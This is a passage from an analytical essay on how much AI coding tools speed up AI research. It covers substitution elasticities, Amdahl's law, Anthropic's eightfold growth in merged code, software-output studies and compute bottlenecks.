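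Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0. Both exponents become −1, and the formula turns into 1/(p/g + (1 − p)).

At σ = 1, the exponent 1/(σ − 1) is undefined, so we take the limit. As σ approaches 1, ln U = ln[p·g^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]/(σ − 1) approaches p × ln g, so the uplift U is g^p. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case.

At σ = 2, the formula becomes p·g + (1 − p), the ordinary weighted average. This average overstates the speedup for a fixed list of tasks, but it is correct if extra code substitutes for other work this easily.

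The table uses p = 0.5. For the last column, suppose the researcher spends half the week coding, which produces experiments, and the other half thinking. The column shows how many experiments would keep total output the same if the researcher did half as much thinking.

| σ | U at g = 1.2 | U at g = 10 | Share of week spent coding at g = 10 | Experiments needed to offset half as much thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
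| 0 | 1.091x | 1.82x | 9% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.093x | 2.31x | 24% | No number is enough |
| 1 | 1.095x | 3.16x | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 1.100x | 5.5x | 91% | 1.67 times as many |

With a 20% speedup, the choice of σ hardly matters. With a tenfold speedup, it changes the answer by a factor of three. An approximation shows why:

ln U ≈ p × ln g + ½ × (σ − 1) × p × (1 − p) × (ln g)²

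Only the second term contains σ. That term grows with the square of ln g, so it is about 160 times as large at g = 10 as at g = 1.2.

Perfect substitutes are an exception even for small speedups. If code could replace all other work equally well, the researcher would spend the whole week coding, and a 20% speedup in coding would raise output by 20% instead of 10%.

For many activities, the formula becomes

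U = [Σ(p_i × g_i^(σ−1))]^(1/(σ−1))

In the illustrative six-activity week, which gave 1.80x under Amdahl's law, the uplift is 1.97x at σ = 0.5, 2.17x at σ = 1 and 2.65x at σ = 2. The range is narrower than in the table because the speedups are smaller. This version assumes the same σ for every pair of activities, which is unlikely. For example, reading may substitute for a meeting much better than for debugging.

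### Can more experiments make up for less thought?

If σ is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of thought, and experiments beyond the number that a researcher's thinking can support are useless. A researcher whose coding becomes ten times faster therefore writes only 1.82 times as much code and spends most of the saved time thinking.

At σ = 0.5, extra experiments help somewhat, but thought is still indispensable. Economists describe production with σ below 1 as having *weak links*. Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that every task is then essential, and unlimited output from some tasks still gives only finite output overall.

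When σ is between 0 and 1, the speedup still has a limit, but it is higher than Amdahl's. If AI does everything except the unaccelerated remainder, r, instantly, the speedup is (1/r)^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 this is the square of Amdahl's limit, so a remainder of 50% allows 4x instead of 2x, and a remainder of 10% allows 100x instead of 10x. At σ = 1 or above, there is no limit. Forecasts of very large speedups therefore depend on σ as well as on the remainder.

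At σ = 1, with equal time shares, doubling the number of experiments makes up for halving the thought, however many experiments the researcher already runs. At σ = 2, four times as many experiments would produce the same output with no thought at all. This seems implausible for research in general, though it might describe some kinds of tuning.

Some evidence suggests that σ is below 1. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which imply a σ below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But those estimates come from differences in the people doing the research, not in how they divided their time, and people may complement each other more or less strongly than coding complements thinking.

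Jones also suggests asking whether progress exploded when an important research task became vastly easier. His example is regression analysis in economics, where computers do calculations that would take a lifetime by hand. He argues that if progress didn't explode, bottlenecks are strong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small time share would also limit the gain. If economists had spent 5% of their time on such calculations, a billionfold speedup would have made them only 2.8 times as productive even at σ = 1.

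Cunningham guesses that AI tools mostly help with substitutes for his other work. They let him do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but much of it is fact-checking, literature reviews and charts that he wouldn't otherwise have spent time on. In one example, someone spends five minutes a day on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours without AI. If the person also spent five minutes a day on reviews before AI, the elasticity of substitution σ is 1. The roughly hundredfold speedup on 1% of the day then raises output by only about 5%, even though the day's work would have taken about twice as long without AI.

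These views may be compatible, because σ depends on how finely one divides the work. Baqaee and Farhi note that sectors of an economy tend to complement each other, while firms within a sector tend to be substitutes. In research, coding and thought may likewise be complements, even though two experiments that test the same idea can easily replace each other. The growth in merged code at Anthropic offers a more direct but still uncertain way to estimate σ between coding and other work.

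### Where hours mislead

The researchers Owen interviewed said that choosing the right question takes little time, but the choice can determine the value of a whole project. This is consistent with the argument about the last hour, because after a researcher has spent a day choosing, a second day may add no more than another day of coding. But a better choice can be worth far more than an extra day of either.

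The time share is therefore the right weight when AI helps researchers choose questions faster, but not when it helps them choose better questions. Suppose choosing questions takes 2% of a researcher's week. Doing it twice as fast saves 1% of the week. If AI instead suggests questions whose answers are worth 20% more, and the rest of the work goes as well as before, the value of the output rises by 20%.

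Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, treats research productivity as the product of four factors: generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. A 20% improvement in any factor raises the product by 20%, however many hours that stage takes. The framework doesn't show how much AI improves any of the factors, and Oettl notes that researchers often go back and forth between the stages.

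So far, AI seems to have helped less with judgement than with running experiments. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement from April 2026 that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". If that is still true, time shares are a better guide to AI's effect today than to the effect of a future system with excellent judgement.

Habit and obligation cause a different problem by stopping people from dividing their time well. Suppose a researcher keeps coding for half the week even though coding is now ten times faster. At σ = 0.5, their uplift is 1.82x instead of 2.31x. At σ = 0 they gain nothing, because they don't do the extra thinking that would make the extra code useful. At σ = 1 the habit does no harm, since half the week is still the best amount of time to spend coding.

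The 1.82x speedup at σ = 0.5 is exactly Amdahl's result, which is probably why Jones associates the law with that elasticity. He averages the speeds of the parts without letting people move time between them. When people can do so freely, Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0.

Obligations that contribute nothing to research can also make useful work look less important than it is. If a researcher has to spend 6 of 40 hours in such meetings, all their output comes from the other 34. Twenty hours of coding are then 50% of their total time but 59% of their productive time, so a small speedup in coding adds more to progress than an estimate based on total time would predict.

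METR lists further reasons why people's hours may not reflect the value of their work. People may misjudge how much time AI saves or spend time learning a tool that will help them only later, and employers find it hard to reward people for using their time most productively. Kwa adds that AI often makes coding more fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs.

The returns to experiments are also very uneven. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One record, set with a new training method called Muon, cut it from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. That was about 7% of the total proportional reduction, five times the average record's share. Two improvements contributed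 by AI systems gained only about 1% each.

Even these figures understate the unevenness, because they leave out failed attempts. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the competition's most active contributors and found that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

Time can still be a reasonable weight when some experiments contribute much more than others. Nobody knows in advance which experiments will succeed, so finding the successes also takes the hours spent on failures. An AI that halves the time for every experiment saves that time whether or not the experiment works. But counting *extra* experiments as equal to the old ones can overstate progress. Researchers usually test their most promising ideas first, so the experiments they add once coding takes less time are likely to be worse on average. The constant-elasticity formula allows for some of this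 decline, but only at a smooth rate determined by σ.

AI can also improve research without saving time, which METR gives as one reason why measures of speed and value differ. Suppose hidden bugs spoil one experiment in ten, and an AI reviewer finds them all before the experiments run. The researcher spends an extra hour a week reading its comments, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week, but the same number of experiments now gives 11% more valid results. A calculation based only on hours would show a small slowdown.

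Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI made them quick, are even harder to value. Their pre-AI time share is zero, so the formula gives no gain from them, however large g is. Using their post-AI time share instead can greatly overstate the gain.

The best solution is to observe how people change their use of time as a task gradually becomes quicker to do. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that, under simplifying assumptions, the value gained is the area under the resulting demand curve. One of them started building personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had already made apps quicker to build, but not enough for him to build any. That suggests the apps were worth little to him, even though they would have taken months to write by hand.

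### Testing ideas instead of judging them

Faster coding might also make good research taste less necessary. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, of which one will work, and each takes a day to code. If they have only one day, they have to rely on taste to choose which idea to try. If AI makes coding ten times faster, they can test all ten that day and find the one that works, even if their taste is poor. Taste still matters for coming up with the ideas, but a researcher with mediocre taste can catch up with one who has better taste.

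An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026 gives this argument some support. Cunningham and Shetty report that he let an agent modify the training program for a small language model, where each training run took about five minutes on one chip. Over about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and kept around 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he hadn't found them himself. Fewer than 3% of the attempts succeeded, which would have been discouraging if he had needed to write each one by hand.

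But the changes were mostly adjustments to existing settings, and Karpathy didn't consider them groundbreaking research. Some changed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. A gain from a new seed is probably luck and may disappear in a different run, so someone still has to judge which results to believe.

Cunningham and Shetty expect this kind of search to run out of easy improvements. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. If 60% of the possible improvements to a program are within the agent's reach, unlimited agent effort still leaves the other 40% for people to find, no faster than before. From a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, they estimate that an agent's search is worth between a week and a month of a professional's work. Running a second agent wouldn't double this, because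 it would mostly find the same improvements. Better models could find harder improvements, and new human discoveries could open up more improvements for agents to find.

Researchers can also rely more on testing and less on judgement when they get results quickly and cheaply. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents may do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can try many variations cheaply. Pre-training, the long first stage of building a large model, is harder because it is expensive to find out whether a change works at full scale. Faster coding doesn't make that test much cheaper, so researchers still have to choose carefully which changes to try.

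The value of σ therefore probably varies between teams at the same company. If coding takes half the week and becomes ten times faster, a team improving prompts might get the 3.16x speedup of the Cobb-Douglas case. A pre-training team with the same time shares might get something closer to Amdahl's 1.82x.

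## What the growth in merged code implies

Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa uses this figure to estimate how much more productive the company's researchers became. If they spent half their time coding before AI, and have divided their time well since, coding agents alone made them about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5 times, because the new code may not be as useful as the old. Studies of ordinary software work also find that much of the extra code never becomes finished software, which is another reason for caution.

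### What Anthropic counted

The eightfold figure is for lines of code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The company describes the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place, 2021–2024 in another and 2024 in a third. The last two baselines are nearly the same because output per person was flat until the end of 2024. Output per person then rose to 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

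Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines of code. The count probably leaves out many scripts that researchers run once and throw away and includes code for products that have little to do with research.

### From code output to researcher uplift

Amdahl's law can't explain an eightfold increase in merged code if coding took half of researchers' time before AI. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), useful code can grow only as fast as all the other work, so the code output multiplier, M, equals the researcher uplift, U, and neither can exceed 2. M could reach 8 only if coding had taken at least 87.5% of researchers' time. So either research doesn't need its activities in fixed proportions, or eight times as many lines is much less than eight times as much useful code.

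Kwa starts by assuming that the lines are comparable. Code output is the time spent coding multiplied by the code produced per hour, so

M = g × (share of time spent coding with AI) / (share before AI)

If researchers divide their time in the best way, the constant-elasticity formula for U also gives their new coding share, p × (g/U)^(σ−1). Substituting it gives

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For each value of σ, only one task speedup, g, is consistent with M = 8. The table shows Kwa's results for p = 50%.

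| σ | Implied speedup in coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83x |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86x |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with how well extra code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly the whole week on it, and a four- or fivefold speedup is enough.

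The two effects cancel this neatly only because M happens to be close to 8. Near σ = 1, Kwa shows that the change in uplift is approximately

Δ ln U ≈ p × (1 − p) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If code output grew to 20 times the baseline, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4x at σ = 0.5 and 6.0x at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's output keeps growing.

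The table also gives some evidence about σ. Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times faster and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which together imply a σ of at least 0.5. Anthropic could test this by measuring how its staff spend their time, though it would have to decide whether directing an agent counts as coding. A coding share close to the old one would suggest a σ of about 1, while a much smaller share would suggest a lower value.

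### The assumed coding share matters more

Kwa keeps the pre-AI coding share, p, at 50% throughout, though he says a fuller analysis should vary it. At σ = 1 the uplift is M^p, so with M = 8, a share of 30% gives 8^0.3 = 1.87x and a share of 70% gives 8^0.7 = 4.29x. Solving the equations for other values of σ gives the following uplifts.

| Coding share before AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
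| 30% | 1.78x | 1.87x | 1.86x |
| 50% | 2.75x | 2.83x | 2.91x |
| 70% | 4.31x | 4.29x | 4.50x |

Changing σ moves the estimated uplift by a few percent, while changing coding's share of researchers' time more than doubles it. At σ = 1, the uplift exceeds 2x only if that share was more than a third, which could depend on whether debugging counts as coding. In the illustrative six-activity week, writing code took 30% of the time, or 50% with debugging included. Including debugging seems right, because researchers usually have to debug code before merging it, but no survey has measured the combined share for frontier researchers.

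The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If other work became 1.3 times faster too, the 2.83x would rise to 3.22x.

### When AI speeds up routine code more

AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, which also tends to be worth less per line. To allow for this, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that substitute poorly for each other (σ = 0.5), and keeps σ = 1 between code as a whole and other work. He assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code would mean a threefold speedup on high-stakes code.

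| Share of coding time on low-stakes code before AI | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Uplift in Kwa's note | Uplift with consistent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33x | 2.76x |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39x | 2.62x |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66x | 2.40x |

Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. A lower share would require routine code to be written more than 45 times faster, and a higher share would leave too little time for careful work on large experiments and code review. His result is therefore 2.33x to 2.66x.

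The last column corrects an inconsistency in these calculations, which Claude had checked but no second person had. The formula for how researchers divide their coding time once they have AI assumes that they divided it in the best way before AI, but the formula for the value of their code implies that they didn't. For example, where the table has them spending 90% of coding time on low-stakes code, the best share under the value formula is 75%. Measuring each kind of code relative to its pre-AI amount removes the inconsistency and gives an uplift of 2.40x to 2.76x. This is still above 2x, but the uplift now rises with the share of low-stakes code instead of falling.

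The uplift could be below 2x if the split were more extreme, with AI making a small amount of routine code more than 20 times faster to write and barely helping with anything else. Kwa finds this implausible because people would presumably still write important code by hand if AI didn't help with it, and they now write very little code by hand.

### Are eight times as many lines eight times as much work?

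The most obvious objection is that AI writes longer code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, and the developers used tools from early 2025. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a real increase of about 4.4 times, which lowers Kwa's range to 1.84x to 2.08x. With consistent weights, the range is 1.92x to 2.06x, so the uplift could be above or below 2x.

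Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the growth. By the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, AI already wrote most of the code. Output has more than tripled since then, and newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors. He is not very confident of this, because people with very productive agents may stop reading the code and so stop trimming it.

A fairly simple experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Someone could take samples of human and AI code from the same company, ask a model to delete every line it can without changing what the programs do, and compare how much of each is left. It would be better to do this separately for product code and research code, since people probably tidy up code they expect to maintain.

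A second objection is that much of the new code does something new but barely useful. At METR, Kwa has seen people chart all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. He notes that the constant-elasticity model already gives extra code a declining value. He also estimates a minimum value for such code, though it is too low to rule out much. Most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speedup on these tasks, and if they choose to spend an hour on one, the result should be worth at least an hour of their usual coding. Code that would have taken 25 hours by hand is then worth at least one hour of usual coding, or 4% of the value of ordinary code per hour of manual work.

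The limit also depends on people choosing well how to spend their time, and a third objection is that they may not. They may write code because they enjoy it, or because colleagues can see code more easily than thinking. Kwa accepts that this happens and may get worse as tools improve, but expects it to matter less than the real value of the code.

The assumption matters a lot if extra code can't replace other work. If researchers code eight times faster but still spend half the week on it out of habit, their uplift is 1.78x instead of 2.75x at σ = 0.5, and there is none at σ = 0. Fixed proportions therefore rule out eight times as much code only if people don't write code they can't use. Someone who already believes that research has strict bottlenecks could take the eightfold increase as evidence of wasted effort.

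Changes in who is counted could also affect the result. Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If sales staff started making occasional changes, the average would fall and the figure would understate the growth. The average would rise if occasional contributors stopped, but Kwa considers a large change of this kind unlikely.

Even if the contributors are the same people, their output may have grown by very different amounts. If a tenth of them produced 53 times as much code and the rest three times as much, the average would be about eight times. At σ = 1 and p = 50%, uplift rises only with the square root of code output, so their average uplift would be 2.3x, compared with 2.8x if everyone produced eight times as much. The average uplift for research would be lower still if the heaviest users worked on products.

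Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave around 2.5 times as much real code, or an uplift of about 1.6x at σ = 1. He is also more worried about which people the average covers. His numbers are guesses too, but none is extreme, and together they bring the result well below 2x.

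To avoid the problem of counting lines, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository without AI. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of the days on which they contributed code in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. If the estimates are right, AI must have helped, because no one could have done that much by hand in a day. But Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The method also counts code that is barely useful, although it corrects for padding.

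### How much extra code becomes finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier, and measured output at six stages: lines of code, files, commits (saved sets of related changes), pull requests (changes proposed for review), the projects they add up to, and releases (projects packaged for users).

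| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, fitted model | Autocomplete and agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28x | Starting point | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.51x | 1.55x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 1.36x | 1.30x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.11x | 1.19x | 2.5x |
| Projects | 1.14x | 1.13x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.10x | 1.09x | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180% with all the tools, but releases rose by only 30%. The pattern is similar in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, while the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received stayed roughly flat.

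To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues assume that each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is how much a small increase in the previous stage's output contributes. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With these values, unlimited code could raise the number of files by at most 59% and releases by less than 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, so they must also help with later stages, as the paper argues.

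If σ between code and a researcher's other work were also 0.25, Kwa's equations would imply that coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times faster and now took 1.5% of researchers' time, which is very hard to believe. But the two estimates measure different things, and 0.25 is a weak estimate even for software. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. They fitted it only to autocomplete users from 2022 and used the same θ and σ at every stage. They also held human effort at the later stages fixed, although people who write code faster can spend more time reviewing it.

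Longer code could also make σ look too low. The largest drop is from lines to files, and this early drop produces the model's low σ. If autocomplete mostly lengthened each file, the drop would be weak evidence of bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers accept or reject each suggestion, but developers can accept longer code than they would have written.

A blog post about the paper, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, applies Amdahl's law to the results. If the growth in commits is the task speedup and the growth in releases is the overall speedup, the accelerated share is 32 to 36% for each generation of tools. This is plausible, according to the post, because developers often say they spend 20 to 40% of their week writing code. But the agreement depends on using commits to measure the task speedup. With lines of code, the share is 13% for autocomplete and 24%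 for all the tools together, so the data don't identify a single fixed share.

### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. Among 802 developers, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The paper's preferred estimate of AI's effect, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46x.

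The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He et al. still regard the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company gave staff unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant.

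Reviewing the new code became harder because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews replaced the missing human reviews. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, although that measure would miss slower damage such as code that is difficult to maintain.

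If coding took half of these developers' time, Kwa's formula at σ = 1 would turn 1.46x into an uplift of 1.21x and 2.09x into 1.45x. Anthropic's much larger figure may reflect better tools and more skilled users, but it is also based on lines instead of pull requests. Lines per developer grew about 1.3 times as much as pull requests did at this company, and about seven times as much in the GitHub data for all tools. Anthropic could narrow the range of plausible uplifts considerably by publishing its growth in merged pull requests alongside its growth in lines.

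### Why research may differ

The AI company Anthropic says that human code review also became a bottleneck there as the amount of code grew, and it now has Claude check every proposed change. Like the company He and colleagues studied, it got past part of the bottleneck by automating some of the review. Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site, so they are useful but not a full replacement for careful human reading.

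*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Some AI developers therefore seem to deal with the review bottleneck by reviewing less, which lets them merge more code but makes it harder to know how valuable that code is.

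Research code often needs less review than product code. A script that tests one idea may only ever be used by its author, who can discard it after seeing the result. The fall from commits to releases in the GitHub data partly reflects packaging, testing and coordination that such a script doesn't need. This is a good reason to expect a higher σ in research than in software products, at least for small experiments. It applies less to code that trains a frontier model, where an unnoticed bug can spoil an expensive run.

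The extra experiments that researchers can run when code takes less effort to write may also be less useful than the earlier ones, just as few of the new iPhone apps seem to have found users. None of these studies measured how often researchers learned something from an experiment, and it can't be inferred from counts of merged lines or pull requests.

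## Waiting for experiments and the limit set by compute

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Surveys and time diaries measure this waiting less accurately than any other activity, because people do other work while they wait. The computing power (*compute*) a company has for experiments is a better guide to how much waiting limits research. One published conversion implies that making researchers 2.83 times as productive, without adding chips, makes research only 1.77 times as fast.

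### Why time diaries miss waiting

Suppose a researcher spends three days coding an experiment, five days waiting for it to run, and two days analyzing the results, for a total of ten days. If AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take five days, so AI can at most halve the total time. Making only the coding ten times faster cuts the total to 7.3 days, a speedup of 1.37x.

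The researcher's diary may show no waiting. If they code and analyse a second experiment during the five-day run, their diary lists ten full days of coding and analysis. Applying Amdahl's law to that diary would leave no unaccelerated time and therefore no limit on the overall speedup, even though neither project can finish in less than five days.

Runs also continue outside working hours. Suppose a researcher codes all day and leaves a 12-hour run going overnight. They never wait, so waiting would have a time share of zero even in a perfect record of their week before AI. If AI then does the coding instantly and starts each run as soon as the last one ends, a cycle takes 12 hours instead of 24, so the run time limits the speedup to 2x.

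### Running several projects at once

A researcher who alternates between two of the ten-day projects is fully occupied, always has one run in progress, and finishes two projects every ten days. If AI makes their coding and analysis ten times faster, each project needs only half a day of their time. Each project still takes five and a half days from start to finish, but the researcher can have many going at once if there are enough chips.

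| Runs the chips can handle at once | Projects finished in ten days | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1x |
| 2 | 4 | 2x |
| 5 | 10 | 5x |
| 10 or more | 20 | 10x |

If a researcher has enough chips for only one run at a time, the tenfold speedup adds nothing to output, and coding at full speed only makes the queue longer. A run may finish in half the time if it gets twice as many chips, but those chips are then unavailable for other runs. A company can get around this limit by buying more compute or by learning more from each run.

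### What researchers expect from 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined each person at their company replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster, which gives 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on separate chips. The interviewees thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

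If we treat these multipliers as Amdahl ceilings, the unaccelerated remainder is between 5% and 50%. This isn't a share of working time, because the estimates also allow for better choices of experiment. The low end is sensitive to how fast the other work gets. If that work becomes 30 times faster instead of instant, an overall speedup of 20x requires a remainder below 2%.

The individual answers vary even more than the summary suggests. The last column shows how much faster a given number of years of normal progress would happen.

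| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x for 3 years' worth, 2x to 2.5x for 10, 3x for 30 |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | 20x for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10x | 10x for 3 years' worth, 2.5x to 3.3x for 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x for 3 years' worth, 5x to 10x for 10 |

The lowest estimate, 1.5x, implies a remainder of 67%. The 20x estimate comes from one person. Researcher 4 expected the speedup to shrink over a longer period, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

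Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said they already had a backlog of experiments, so more labour wouldn't help enormously. They disagreed about how much more they could get out of the same chips with extra labour. Their estimates of the speedup to the experimental part of a project ranged from 5% to fivefold if there were no bugs, and from 5% to tenfold if experiments were run at a smaller scale wherever possible.

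Faster coding helps small experiments most, because coding time usually limits how many of them researchers can run. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2. Large runs also lose little time to bugs, since researchers usually find those in smaller trials first.

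Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. One objected that real AI systems would be much better than people at some things and worse at others, rather than equal in everything but speed. The interviews took place before researchers used coding agents widely, so the answers are guesses about a distant scenario. They are still evidence that people who run these experiments expect far less than a 900-fold gain.

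### From researcher uplift to overall speedup

For smaller gains in labour, Kwa uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, who sets it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt begins with the assumption that if employees worked X times faster and had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times faster. The exponents on labour and compute should therefore add up to one. His best guess is

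overall research speedup = U^0.55 × C^0.45

Here U is researcher uplift and C is how many times more experiment compute the company has than it would have had without AI. If AI doesn't lead to any extra compute, C is 1. The 2.83x uplift that Kwa infers from merged code then speeds up research by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. Doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x.

Greenblatt is uncertain about the exponents and also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The formula covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods. He attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. The overall speedup in AI progress is therefore two thirds of the algorithmic speedup plus one third.

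| Researcher uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 | All AI progress, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic) | 1.14x | 1.27x | 1.36x | 1.18x |
| 2.5x (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.32x | 1.66x | 1.90x | 1.44x |
| 2.83x (from merged code) | 1.37x | 1.77x | 2.07x | 1.51x |
| 4x (reported by Anthropic's staff) | 1.52x | 2.14x | 2.64x | 1.76x |
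| Uplift needed for 2x | 10x | 3.5x | 2.7x | 5.3x |

The choice of exponent matters about as much as the uplift. The company's definition of progress also matters, since doubling all AI progress takes an uplift of 5.3x instead of 3.5x.

Coding agents also need chips, which could lower C below 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If agents took 10% of the compute that would otherwise run experiments, the 1.77x speedup would fall to 1.69x.

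The formula gives the speedup at a particular moment and leaves out diminishing returns. If researchers find the easier improvements first, the same uplift will produce a smaller speedup later.

### Testing the exponents

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how the exponents could be estimated from spending. If a company does its research at the lowest possible cost, an input's share of spending equals its exponent, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training frontier models. With a labour exponent of one third, an uplift of 2.83x raises the pace of research by a factor of 1.41, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 8x. But spending reflects only what a company believes about its inputs, and a company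 that can't hire good researchers fast enough will spend less on them than they are worth.

Greenblatt's formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over this period. If companies respond by spending a larger share of their budget on compute, then labour and compute are substitutes. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58.

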